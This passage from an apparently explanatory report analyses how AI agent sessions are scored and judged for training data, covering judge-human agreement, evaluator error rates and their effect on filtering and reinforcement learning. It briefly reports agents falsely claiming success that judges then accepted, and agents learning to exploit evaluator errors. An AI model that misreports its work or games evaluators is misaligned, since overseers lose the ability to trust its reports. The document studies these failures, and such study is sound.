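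### Do people agree with the ranking?

Li and colleagues picked a high-, a middle- and a low-scoring session for each of 300 tasks that had at least three passing sessions. Five software engineering students compared the sessions in pairs without seeing the scores. Each of the 900 pairs went to one student, who saw it in both orders.

In 176 pairs the verdict changed with the order, and the researchers treated these as ties. In the other 724, the students agreed with the score 78.7% of the time, and 85.2% of the time when a high-scoring session was paired with a low-scoring one. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same pairs and agreed with the score 75.4% of the time. If ties count as half agreement, the students' overall figure falls from 78.7% to 73%.

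The students' criteria included efficient exploration and recovery from errors, which the score is also meant to measure, so some agreement between the score and their judgments was to be expected. Only one student judged each pair, so there is no measure of how often two students would have agreed.

The disagreements show what is missing from the log. In a task from the Python type checker mypy, Claude preferred a session that traced a crash to a missing flag and fixed it in one line. The higher-scoring session duplicated some lookup code and left the underlying timing problem in place. In another task, both agents made the same one-line fix, but the agent that reproduced the bug and tested the repair scored lower than the one that stopped without running a test.

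### The training experiment

The sessions came from Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), a collection of 258,134 sessions by Qwen3-Coder-480B, of which 155,144 passed their tests. Li and colleagues removed those too long for their training setup, which left 38,382. This probably excluded some examples of agents recovering from serious trouble.

They then selected one set of 1,024 sessions with each of several methods and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-Coder-30B on each set, using the same settings. The sets had similar mixes of tasks and sources. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each trained model solved.

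| Training sessions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Lowest scores | 21.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Best on the guardrail alone | 25.2% |
| High scores, with lengths matched to the random set | 27.0% |
| Highest scores | 27.6% |
| Chosen by a GPT-4o judge | 28.4% |

The order is as hoped, and choosing short sessions did not produce the same gain. The judge, using a four-criterion rubric, did slightly better than the score.

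Li and colleagues estimate that judging the 38,382 sessions with GPT-4o would cost about $2,750, and judging the whole collection $18,600. Their program can score the whole collection in about three processor hours, for 10 to 20 cents. Selecting sessions at random costs nothing. But Together AI put the cost of generating the sessions at $130,000, so judging all of them with GPT-4o would add only 14%. The saving matters most to someone who downloads the sessions for free or wants to score them many times.

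Some of the selected behavior carried over to the students. The student trained on the highest-scoring sessions averaged 51 steps per task, compared with 58 for the student trained on random sessions and 63 for the one trained on the lowest-scoring sessions. But it didn't learn to change its approach after errors. Its training sessions averaged 0.83 on that measure, while its own sessions averaged 0.19, below the 0.27 of the student trained on random sessions.

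### How much of the gain could be chance?

The difference between 27.6% and 24.8% is 14 tasks out of 500. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.276 \times 0.724 + 0.248 \times 0.752}{500}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points, the same size as the gain itself. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.6 to +8.2 points. If the two training sets were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 31% of the time.

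This overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because both students attempted the same tasks. In a paired comparison, the result depends only on the tasks that exactly one student solved. A gap of 14 tasks would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if there were no more than about 50 such tasks.

That seems unlikely, because repeated runs of the same agent differ by more than that. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five runs but only 15.5% in all five, so two of its runs had different outcomes on at least 75 tasks on average. The overall scores of identical runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real gain of 2 points typically takes about nine runs per agent.

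Li and colleagues trained each student only once, so training itself also adds an unknown amount of variation. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring sets is better supported, at 29 tasks, or about two standard errors. In the lowest-scoring set, 64% of the sessions had a fault that the guardrail detects, compared with 1% in the highest-scoring set. The experiment therefore supports avoiding the worst passing sessions more strongly than it supports selecting the best ones.

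The more detailed results are too noisy to interpret. Li and colleagues report that the score helped most on hard tasks, by 4.5 points, but that is the difference between solving three tasks and solving one. When they selected new training sets without the intent measure, the result fell from 27.6% to 23.0%. That drop is surprisingly large for a measure that seems to depend on wording, but it is less than two standard errors.

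The result may also depend on the test setup. In Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*, the same 30-billion-parameter model solved 50% to 52% of nearly the same tasks without extra training, about twice as many as in Li and colleagues' experiment. Nebius allowed long sessions and automatically repaired the model's malformed tool calls. The three-point gain may disappear in a setup where the model already performs this much better.

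### More sessions or better ones?

Li and colleagues kept the number of sessions fixed, so their experiment can't show whether a developer should rank sessions or collect more. Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, compared these two approaches in 16 experiments with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Han's sessions appear to be the 67,074 that Nebius released, of which 32,161 passed their tests.

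Han's score also comes from the log alone. Half of it measures efficiency, based on how rarely the agent repeats a similar action after an error and how short the session is compared with others on the same task. The other half measures how varied the agent's actions are and how often it uses the file names and error types it has seen.

A model of this size and age solves only about 1% of SWE-bench Verified, too few tasks to compare training sets, so Han measured the student's average loss on sessions it had not seen in training. A lower loss means that the student predicts the teacher's words and actions better. (Together AI reached 43.0% on SWE-bench Verified with a newer 4-billion-parameter model trained on its full set of passing sessions.)

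Doubling a random selection from 500 to 1,000 sessions reduced the loss by 12.6%. Choosing the 500 highest-scoring sessions instead of a random 500 reduced it by 0.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Part of the gain from doubling may come from longer training, since each student model went through its sessions twice, so doubling the sessions also doubled the number of updates.

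Loss also may not reliably indicate an agent's ability. The random selections included failed sessions, yet removing all the failures did not reduce the loss. None of the 16 trained models produced correctly formatted tool calls, so they would have needed further help to work as agents.

At 2,000 sessions, ranking seemed to matter more. The student trained on the highest-scoring sessions had a 3.6% lower loss than the one trained on random sessions, a statistically significant difference. Han interprets this as a sign that quality matters more as the dataset grows.

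### Testing with the score that selected the data

That 3.6% comes from a test set called Gold, which Han drew from the top 10% of sessions, ranked by the same score used to select the training data. The other two test sets were a random sample that excluded the Gold sessions and a sample from the bottom 10%. The table shows the loss of the two students trained on 2,000 sessions.

| Test sessions | Trained on random sessions | Trained on highest-scoring sessions | Effect of ranking on the loss |
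|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring (Gold) | 0.3871 | 0.3732 | 3.6% lower |
| Random | 0.3939 | 0.3943 | 0.1% higher |
| Lowest-scoring | 0.4190 | 0.4269 | 1.9% higher |

The advantage disappears on random sessions and reverses on low-scoring ones. Even if Gold sessions made up a tenth of the random set, as they would in a fully random sample, the advantage would be only about 0.3%. Doubling the data, by contrast, has nearly the same effect on all three test sets.

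A student best predicts sessions like those it was trained on, and this would happen with any score that selects sessions with something in common. Suppose a researcher ranked sessions by how often the agent wrote the word "carefully". A student trained on the top sessions would learn to predict that word more often and would have a lower loss on other sessions full of it. The test would appear to confirm that the word is a sign of quality, even if it had nothing to do with quality.

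The results for students trained on low-scoring sessions fit this explanation. On the Gold set, the student trained on the 500 lowest-scoring sessions did significantly worse than the one trained on the 500 highest-scoring sessions. Han takes this as confirmation that the score captures meaningful differences. But on the lowest-scoring test set, the student trained on the lowest-scoring sessions had the lowest loss of the 500-session students Han reports on that test. The score picks up a consistent difference between sessions, but these results can't show that it is a difference in quality.

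The experiment was supposed to test whether the score identifies good sessions. If the score were already known to do this, the Gold set would be a reasonable test, because a developer wants the student to imitate good sessions and doesn't care how well it predicts bad ones.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem in their main experiment because solving a SWE-bench task doesn't depend on their score, but one of their supporting checks has it. They report that among sessions of 25 to 40 steps, the score perfectly separates the highest-scoring training set from the lowest-scoring one. That result was almost guaranteed because they had used the score to create the two sets.

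## How often do judges agree with human experts?

To test a judge, researchers collect sessions, ask people to label each one a success or a failure, and run the judge on the same sessions. They count its false positives and false negatives, treating the human labels as the correct answers. If a human label is wrong, a judge that gets the session right is marked wrong.

### Agreement beyond chance

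The simplest summary is the percentage of sessions on which the judge and the experts agree. This is misleading when most sessions fail. Suppose experts accept 10 of 100 sessions and a judge also accepts 10, but only 5 are the same. They agree on 90% of sessions, even though the experts rejected half of the sessions the judge accepted.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
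| Experts accept | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Experts reject | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 90% of sessions, but half of the sessions it accepts are bad. A judge that rejected every session would also agree with the experts 90% of the time, because the experts reject 90% of sessions.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement chance alone would produce:

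$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides kept their acceptance rates but chose sessions at random. In the example, both would by chance accept a session 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and reject it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so $p_e$ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The judge that rejects everything gets a kappa of 0. If half of the sessions were good and the judge accepted half, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

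*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is an Apple benchmark in which a model plays the user and an agent works with images and software tools. One of its judges checks whether the simulated user behaved plausibly. That judge agreed with a human annotator on 77 of 100 sessions, but the annotator had passed 90 of them, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.14, and the judge flagged just 4 of the 10 sessions in which the annotator found that the simulated user had failed.

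Kappa depends on how common success is, so values from different datasets aren't strictly comparable. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, reports a lower kappa for single rubric criteria than for whole sessions, even though the judge was about equally accurate on both. Kappa also treats false positives and false negatives alike, but a developer filtering training data usually cares more about false positives, so kappa is best read alongside the rates of both errors.

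### The 2025 baseline

AgentRewardBench (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of judges for web agents. It contains 1,302 sessions from agents built on four models, covering 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. Six experts labelled whether the agent in each session achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it looped through actions without making progress. A second annotator labelled some of the sessions again and agreed with the first about whether the agent had succeeded 89.3% of the time.

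Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges, and none had a precision above 70% in identifying successful sessions. The table compares some of them with the benchmarks' own rule-based checks.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, reading a text version of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seeing the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
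| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% |

The low precision is partly because the agents usually failed: experts accepted only about 27% of the sessions. At that success rate, the GPT-4o judge's figures imply that it wrongly accepted roughly 13% of the failures.

The rules had the opposite weakness and rejected 44% of the valid sessions. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, but the check required an exact match with the park's name and rejected the answer. The rules also reversed the experts' ranking of two agents on the benchmark WebArena. Experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42% and Qwen2.5-VL 33%, while the rules gave them 26% and 30%.

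Many of the judges' errors came from accepting the agent's false claims. In one session, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product from the first row but wrote that it had the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. In another session, the agent put a box of cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge reported that the agent had bought it.

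Repetition was easy to detect, and the best judges had an F1 of about 88. Side effects were much harder, and no judge scored above 22. GPT-4o caught 92% of the sessions with side effects, but more than nine in ten of the sessions it flagged had none.

Newer judges have exceeded 70% precision. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) reports that general-purpose models judging AgentRewardBench sessions reached 77% to 89% precision. However, their recall fell to between 35% and 65%, so the strictest judge discarded about two thirds of the good sessions. The judges still had difficulty detecting side effects, with F1 scores of 27 to 34.

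Some of the difference between judges comes from their thresholds rather than their ability to tell good sessions from bad. If a judge returns a probability, developers can make it stricter by raising the probability required to accept a session. *SeekJudge* (2026) accounts for this by comparing judges at the same false positive rate on AgentRewardBench. At that rate, its 9-billion-parameter judge accepted 70% of the good sessions, while an older judge, CUAJudge, accepted 54%. A stricter threshold can't explain this gap, so the newer judge is better at telling good sessions from bad.

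### Testing the Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues built a test set, CUAVerifierBench, because no existing set had human labels for both outcome and process. All of its sessions come from Fara-7B, a small web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 of them, and outside annotators supplied by the company Browserbase labelled another 106, with at least two annotators per session.

The table shows how well three judges' verdicts on outcome matched those of human experts. The WebVoyager evaluator and WebJudge each appear twice, once with their original model and once with GPT-5.2, the model that the Universal Verifier uses. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

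| Judge | Model | In-house: FPR | FNR | Kappa | Outside: FPR | FNR | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

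The Universal Verifier almost never accepted a session that the annotators had rejected. But it rejected nearly a third of the sessions they had accepted, which is tolerable for a filter if more sessions are easy to generate.

Using a stronger model mainly made the older judges stricter. On the in-house sessions, WebVoyager's false positive rate fell from 0.45 to 0.10, but its false negative rate rose from 0.24 to 0.44. WebJudge's kappa fell from 0.44 to 0.33.

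Rosset and colleagues' experiments only partly support their view that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its structure. When they ran it on GPT-4o, its kappa on the in-house sessions was 0.53, well above WebVoyager's 0.31 with the same model. But its false positive rate was 0.36, not far below WebVoyager's 0.45. The structure improves overall agreement with any of the models, but the near-zero false positive rate depends on GPT-5.2.

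Evidence from phone agents is less favorable to elaborate judges. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared six judging methods on 931 sessions that graduate students had labelled. The simplest method gives a model the task, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the session. It reached 90.9% accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash, and none of the five purpose-built methods was significantly more accurate with any of the five models tested. WebJudge scored 3.1 points lower and used about 20 times as many tokens. Excluding the two weakest methods, the choice of model explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of method 11%.

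The study didn't include the Universal Verifier, and half of its sessions were successes, which makes the test easier than one with few successes. Still, a developer with phone sessions to filter should probably try a plain prompt with a good model first.

The two models also tended to make opposite errors. Wang and colleagues looked at the sessions that at least four of the five purpose-built methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of these 48 sessions were good ones that the methods rejected, often because they relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were bad sessions that the methods accepted, typically ones where the agent had done only part of the task or ignored a condition such as "nearest".

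### How well do people agree with each other?

The outside annotators of CUAVerifierBench agreed on outcome in 79.6% of sessions, which corresponds to the kappa of 0.57 mentioned earlier, and on process in 72.8%. When Rosset and colleagues applied their 0.8 cut-off to the annotators' rubric scores, agreement on process fell to 68.9% and kappa to 0.36. Two annotators often gave similar scores that fell on opposite sides of the cut-off.

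Rosset and colleagues take this as confirmation that process is inherently more subjective than outcome. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) suggests that agreement depends a lot on what annotators are asked. Its annotators judged which subgoal each step of a desktop session pursued, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. Their agreement with an independent reviewer had a kappa of at least 0.85 on all four questions. People can evidently agree on what happened at a step, but they may still disagree about how good the whole session was, which is what a process score has to express.

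### Correction or anchoring?

The outside annotators judged each session twice. In the first round, they saw the task, the agent's session and the Universal Verifier's rubric without scores. They then saw the judge's verdict and scores, and reported whether they agreed. The table shows how the outcome judgments changed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 79.6% | 82.5% |
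| Kappa between annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Kappa between judge and annotators | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Judge's false positive rate | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Judge's false negative rate | 0.62 | 0.35 |

The annotators changed 34 outcome labels (16.6%), and 33 of the new labels matched the judge's. In 31 cases, the label changed from success to failure. This made failure labels more common and raised the agreement expected by chance, which also explains why kappa between annotators fell while their raw agreement rose.

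Some of the changes were clearly corrections. One annotator described a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set all the right filters, so the annotator trusted the result, but the judge identified a cheaper car in the same list. In another session, the agent listed services at UPS pick-up points that sounded plausible. The annotator rechecked the screenshots only after reading the judge's reasons, and found that none of them showed those services.

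The rest could be anchoring, the tendency to move towards an answer one has just seen. The annotators read a confident, detailed argument for one side before accepting or rejecting it. Nobody tested how often they would also have accepted an equally detailed argument for the opposite verdict, or a deliberately wrong one. When the judge disagreed with the annotators, it had usually given a failing verdict, so both explanations predict a shift towards failure and the direction of the changes can't distinguish between them.

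This matters for the headline result because the outside labels used to compare the three judges were given after the annotators had seen the Universal Verifier's verdicts, so it was the only judge that could have influenced them. Rosset and colleagues' claim that the Universal Verifier agrees with humans as well as humans agree with each other also rests on these labels. Its kappa with them was 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. Against the labels given before the annotators saw its verdicts, its kappa was 0.39, clearly below the annotators' 0.57, and it rejected 62% of the sessions they had accepted. The claim holds up better on process, where kappa was 0.43 for the judge and 0.36 to 0.45 between annotators.

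The researcher who designed the judge measured each version against the in-house labels for those 140 sessions, so the design may fit those sessions better than new ones.

### Disputed labels

Rosset and colleagues also had one of their experts review 30 AgentRewardBench sessions that Lù and colleagues' annotators had labeled successful. The expert considered 8 of them failures. In one, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot.

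With a sample of only 30, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 14% and 44%. The reviewer also applied the guidelines behind the Universal Verifier, which another expert might find too strict. The review covered only sessions that the original annotators had marked as successes, so it could not find good sessions they had wrongly failed.

Even so, it shows how a label set can limit what a test can measure. If 8 in 30 sessions labeled as successes are really failures, a perfect judge would reject those sessions, and the benchmark would record a false negative rate of 27%. A judge tuned to score well on those labels would have to learn to accept the failures.

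### What matching human agreement shows

If a judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, it probably makes no more errors, measured against their labels, than another annotator would. That is useful to know if the alternative is hiring another annotator, but it is easy to overinterpret.

Researchers usually compare the judge with a majority vote but compare people with one another individually, which can make a judge look better than the people when it is only as accurate. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. Two of them will agree on 68% of sessions, but their majority is right about 90% of the time. A judge that is also right 80% of the time will agree with that majority on 74% of sessions. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports a real example in which the task was to spot invented values in long transcripts. The judge's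 kappa with the majority of four experts was 0.71, while the experts' agreement with one another was only 0.40. The paper attributes the gap to the vote, which averages out differences in how strict each expert was.

Agreement rates don't show whether a judge's errors are scattered or systematic. Two careful people mostly disagree about borderline sessions, and their mistakes tend to cancel out over a large set. An automated judge applies the same model to every session, so if it misses unfinished purchases, it will miss them throughout the set.

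Good agreement on one set of sessions may also fail to carry over to others. WebVoyager reported a kappa of 0.70 between its evaluator and human labels on 300 tasks, the same as between people. The evaluator used GPT-4V and judged agents from 2024. In CUAVerifierBench, the same method's kappa was 0.31 on one set of sessions and 0.13 on the other.

### A blind comparison

Ma and colleagues avoided several of these problems when they chose the main judge for MM-ToolSandBox. They sampled 100 sessions, 20 from each of five agents, and three experts labelled all of them without seeing any judge's verdict. The experts received the same instructions and information as the judges. They agreed with one another 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78, and their majority accepted 44 sessions. The table compares four judges with that majority. The precision column follows from the two error rates.

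| Judge | Kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 93% |

The judges came close to the experts' kappa of 0.78, but none reached it, even though comparison with a majority favors the judge. Their closeness suggests that a clear rubric and equal access to the evidence account for much of the agreement. The top three judges' kappas are too close to rank on 100 sessions.

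The error rates differ much more. Qwen has the highest kappa, but one in five of the sessions it accepted was bad, compared with about one in 17 for Claude. Ma and colleagues chose Claude to score agents for that reason, and they accept that its strictness makes every agent look somewhat worse than it is. The case for Claude is at least as strong for filtering training data.

Ma and colleagues then had three of the judges score every agent in the benchmark. The ranking of the agents barely changed, but the Qwen judge favored Qwen agents. It scored them 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge did, while it scored other agents only 1.3 points higher. The Claude judge showed no such preference. The effect is also inconsistent across studies. In Wang and colleagues' phone study, the Qwen judge was harsher on failed sessions from its own model family.

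### Can an AI agent design the judge?

Labelled sessions can also guide the design of a judge, since developers can check whether each change raises agreement with the labels. The researcher who built the Universal Verifier ran 32 experiments over three weeks and raised its outcome kappa from near zero to about 0.7. Rosset and colleagues gave the same job to Claude Code, a coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6.

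In one version of the experiment, Rosset and colleagues deleted all the prompts and left the agent with the program code and the general design principles. The agent had to raise kappa without raising the false positive rate, and the system automatically reversed any change that broke this rule. A second agent checked that the first wasn't copying test examples into the prompts. After about a day, kappa levelled off at around 0.55. The researchers describe this as 70% of expert quality in 5% of the time, though 0.55 is closer to 80% of the expert's 0.7.

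The agent read the session logs less deeply than the researcher had. It mostly adjusted thresholds or tightened the wording that had caused a particular error, and rarely found general rules like the researcher's. It also had a considerable advantage, because the code already contained the sequence of steps the researcher had worked out.

In the other version, the agent started from the researcher's finished prompts and raised kappa slightly. Its most useful change was to the code, which now had the judge calculate the session's rubric score before deciding the outcome. If the score was 95% or more, the judge had to name a specific critical problem before failing the session.

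It is hard to tell how much of that last improvement is real, because kappa varies from run to run even with identical prompts. According to its log, the agent reversed one set of changes because kappa had dropped, reran the judge without any changes to measure this variation, and then restored the set and kept it. The agent also tuned the judge on the same 140 sessions it used to measure progress, so a fair test would need new sessions with new labels.

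## What do an evaluator's mistakes do to the training data?

Precision, as the first worked example showed, depends on the pool of sessions as well as on the evaluator. The simplest case to calculate is an evaluator whose error rates stay fixed while the agent trains. (An agent that learns to exploit the errors raises their rate, which is a separate problem.)

### From error rates to precision

Let $p$ be the share of good sessions in the pool, $t$ the true positive rate (the share of good sessions that the evaluator accepts) and $f$ the false positive rate. Out of $N$ sessions, $pN$ are good, and the evaluator accepts $ptN$ of them. It also accepts $(1-p)fN$ of the bad ones. The precision of the kept set is therefore

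$$\text{precision} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 sessions and two judges, using the error rates Rosset and colleagues measured on their in-house sessions. The WebVoyager evaluator with GPT-4o had $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.45$, and the Universal Verifier had $t = 0.68$ and $f = 0.01$.

| Good sessions in the pool | WebVoyager: good kept | Bad kept | Precision | Universal Verifier: good kept | Bad kept | Precision |
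|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5,320 | 1,350 | 80% | 4,760 | 30 | 99% |
| 20% | 1,520 | 3,600 | 30% | 1,360 | 80 | 94% |
| 2% | 152 | 4,410 | 3% | 136 | 98 | 58% |

The WebVoyager evaluator keeps more good sessions in every row, but when only 20% of the pool is good, 70% of the sessions it keeps are bad.

The same formula can be written as a ratio of good to bad sessions:

$$\frac{\text{good kept}}{\text{bad kept}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

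Filtering multiplies the pool's ratio of good to bad sessions by $t/f$, the evaluator's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. This factor is 1.7 for the WebVoyager evaluator and 68 for the Universal Verifier. This is why false positives matter so much for imitation training. Halving the Universal Verifier's false positive rate would double its factor, while accepting every good session would raise it by less than 50%.

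A very low false positive rate is also hard to measure. Only about 60 of the in-house sessions were bad, so one more wrongly accepted session would more than double the Universal Verifier's rate of 0.01. On the outside annotators' sessions, the same judge had $t = 0.69$ and $f = 0.08$. Those rates lower its precision from 94% to 68% when 20% of the pool is good, and from 58% to 15% when 2% is good.

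### Error rates are not constant

The table assumes that $t$ and $f$ stay fixed as $p$ changes. This assumption often fails, because harder tasks and different environments also change the error rates. Sun and colleagues found that a single-prompt judge accepted 15.4% of the bad sessions on phones but 27.9% on desktop computers.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of evaluator errors in reinforcement learning. One of these studies tested a model judge that had no reference answers. The judge rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. As the models writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 32% to 83%, probably because a strong model's mistakes look more plausible.

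A better teacher therefore raises precision less than it would if $f$ stayed fixed, as the formula assumes. Suppose a developer using a judge with $t = 0.9$ switches from a teacher that succeeds 20% of the time to one that succeeds 70% of the time. If $f$ stays at 0.32, precision rises from 41% to 87%. If the new teacher's mistakes raise $f$ to 0.83, precision rises only to 72%.

### Sampling until something passes

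Developers often let the teacher attempt a task many times and keep whatever passes. Suppose the task is impossible, so every attempt is bad. The evaluator rejects one attempt with probability $1-f$. If its errors are independent, it rejects all $n$ attempts with probability $(1-f)^n$, so the chance that at least one false success enters the training set is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

| False positive rate | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
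|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.08 | 8% | 28% | 74% | 99.5% |
| 0.45 | 45% | 91% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Resampling also shifts the training set towards tasks where precision is worst. Suppose the teacher solves half of the tasks 70% of the time and can't solve the other half at all, and the evaluator has $t = 0.69$ and $f = 0.08$. With one attempt per task, the kept set has a precision of 82%. If the developer allows up to 16 attempts and keeps the first one that passes, precision falls to 55%, because most of the impossible tasks now add a failed session to the kept set.

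In practice, an evaluator's errors on the same task tend to be correlated. If the tests for one impossible task in ten accept any patch, and the tests for the other nine accept none, $f$ averages 0.1. The formula predicts a false success on 81% of the tasks after 16 attempts, but the true figure is 10%. False successes occur on fewer tasks than the formula predicts, but on those tasks they are certain from the first attempt.

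### What false negatives cost

False negatives make the training set smaller or increase the number of attempts needed to build it. If a fraction $p$ of attempts are good and the evaluator keeps a fraction $t$ of those, it takes $1/(pt)$ attempts on average to keep one good session. When 20% of attempts are good, that is 5 attempts with a perfect evaluator, 6.6 with the WebVoyager evaluator and 7.4 with the Universal Verifier.

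The more serious harm is the loss of particular methods. Rejecting good sessions at random leaves the mix of methods unchanged, but if an evaluator consistently rejects one valid approach, the student is never trained on it.

Overly strict tests, like those in SWE-bench Verified, can reject reasonable fixes. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited the tests of 2,001 tasks from SWE-Gym. Two language models compared each test with the task description and flagged requirements that seemed too strict. Coding agents then wrote alternative fixes that followed the description and ran the tests on them. In 55% of the tasks, the tests rejected a fix that at least one of the models considered reasonable. One test, for the data-versioning tool DVC, relies on a private method and a private flag that the task description never mentions.

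These flaws are most common in tasks that no session passes. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of training tasks, 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter model failed in all eight attempts had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Many pipelines drop unsolved tasks as too hard, although the model can do some of them. On one task from the Python library Moto, adding a sentence to the description raised the model's passes from zero to seven out of eight.

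Language models made most of the judgments about whether an alternative fix was reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the flagged requirements without knowing the verdicts, and in 33 cases both found that neither the description nor the code settled the point.

### The threshold for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning there is no kept set, because rejected attempts also affect the model. Suppose the evaluator gives a reward of 1 for accepting an attempt and 0 for rejecting it, and let $p$ now be the model's true success rate on a task. The expected reward is

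$$\mathbb{E}[r] = pt + (1-p)f = f + (t-f)\,p$$

The first term, $f$, is the same whatever the model does, so it cancels when training subtracts the group average. This leaves the true success rate multiplied by $t-f$, a difference statisticians call Youden's index. A good attempt receives an average reward of $t$, and a bad one receives $f$. If $t$ is greater than $f$, random errors weaken the training signal but don't reverse it. If they are equal, the reward doesn't distinguish good attempts from bad ones, and if $f$ is greater, training favors bad attempts.

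For the WebVoyager evaluator $t-f$ is 0.31, and for the Universal Verifier it is 0.67. Training also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so in a large group the average advantage of a good attempt exceeds that of a bad one by

$$\frac{t-f}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = f + (t-f)\,p$$

In the earlier example, where two of ten attempts succeed, a perfect check gives successes an advantage of 2 and failures an advantage of −0.5, a difference of 2.5. The average difference falls to 1.9 with the Universal Verifier's error rates and to 0.6 with the WebVoyager evaluator's.

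*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models training over many updates. In this model, the probability of a bad answer falls towards zero if $t > f$, stays the same if $t = f$, and rises towards one if $t < f$. When $t > f$, errors change the speed of learning but not the final result.

The theory applies only if the evaluator's errors depend solely on whether the attempt is good. The model must also already succeed sometimes, or there is nothing to reinforce. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. With that penalty, evaluator errors lower the model's final performance as well as slowing its learning.

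To test the threshold, Rad and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and randomly flipped some of the test results. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems, averaged over five runs.

| $f$ | False negative rate | $t-f$ | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
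| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. The claim about the final result is less certain, because training stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still well behind.

The two rows with $t-f = 0.3$ show that false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula for the difference in advantage explains why. At a success rate of 12.8%, the difference is 1.56 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 when they are all false positives. When success is rare, false positives mix the few real successes with many false ones. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also found that false positives did more harm in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though the differences were small. The model's average score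 was 48.4 with a clean evaluator, 47.8 with 10% false negatives and 46.8 with 10% false positives.

### How much random noise can training tolerate?

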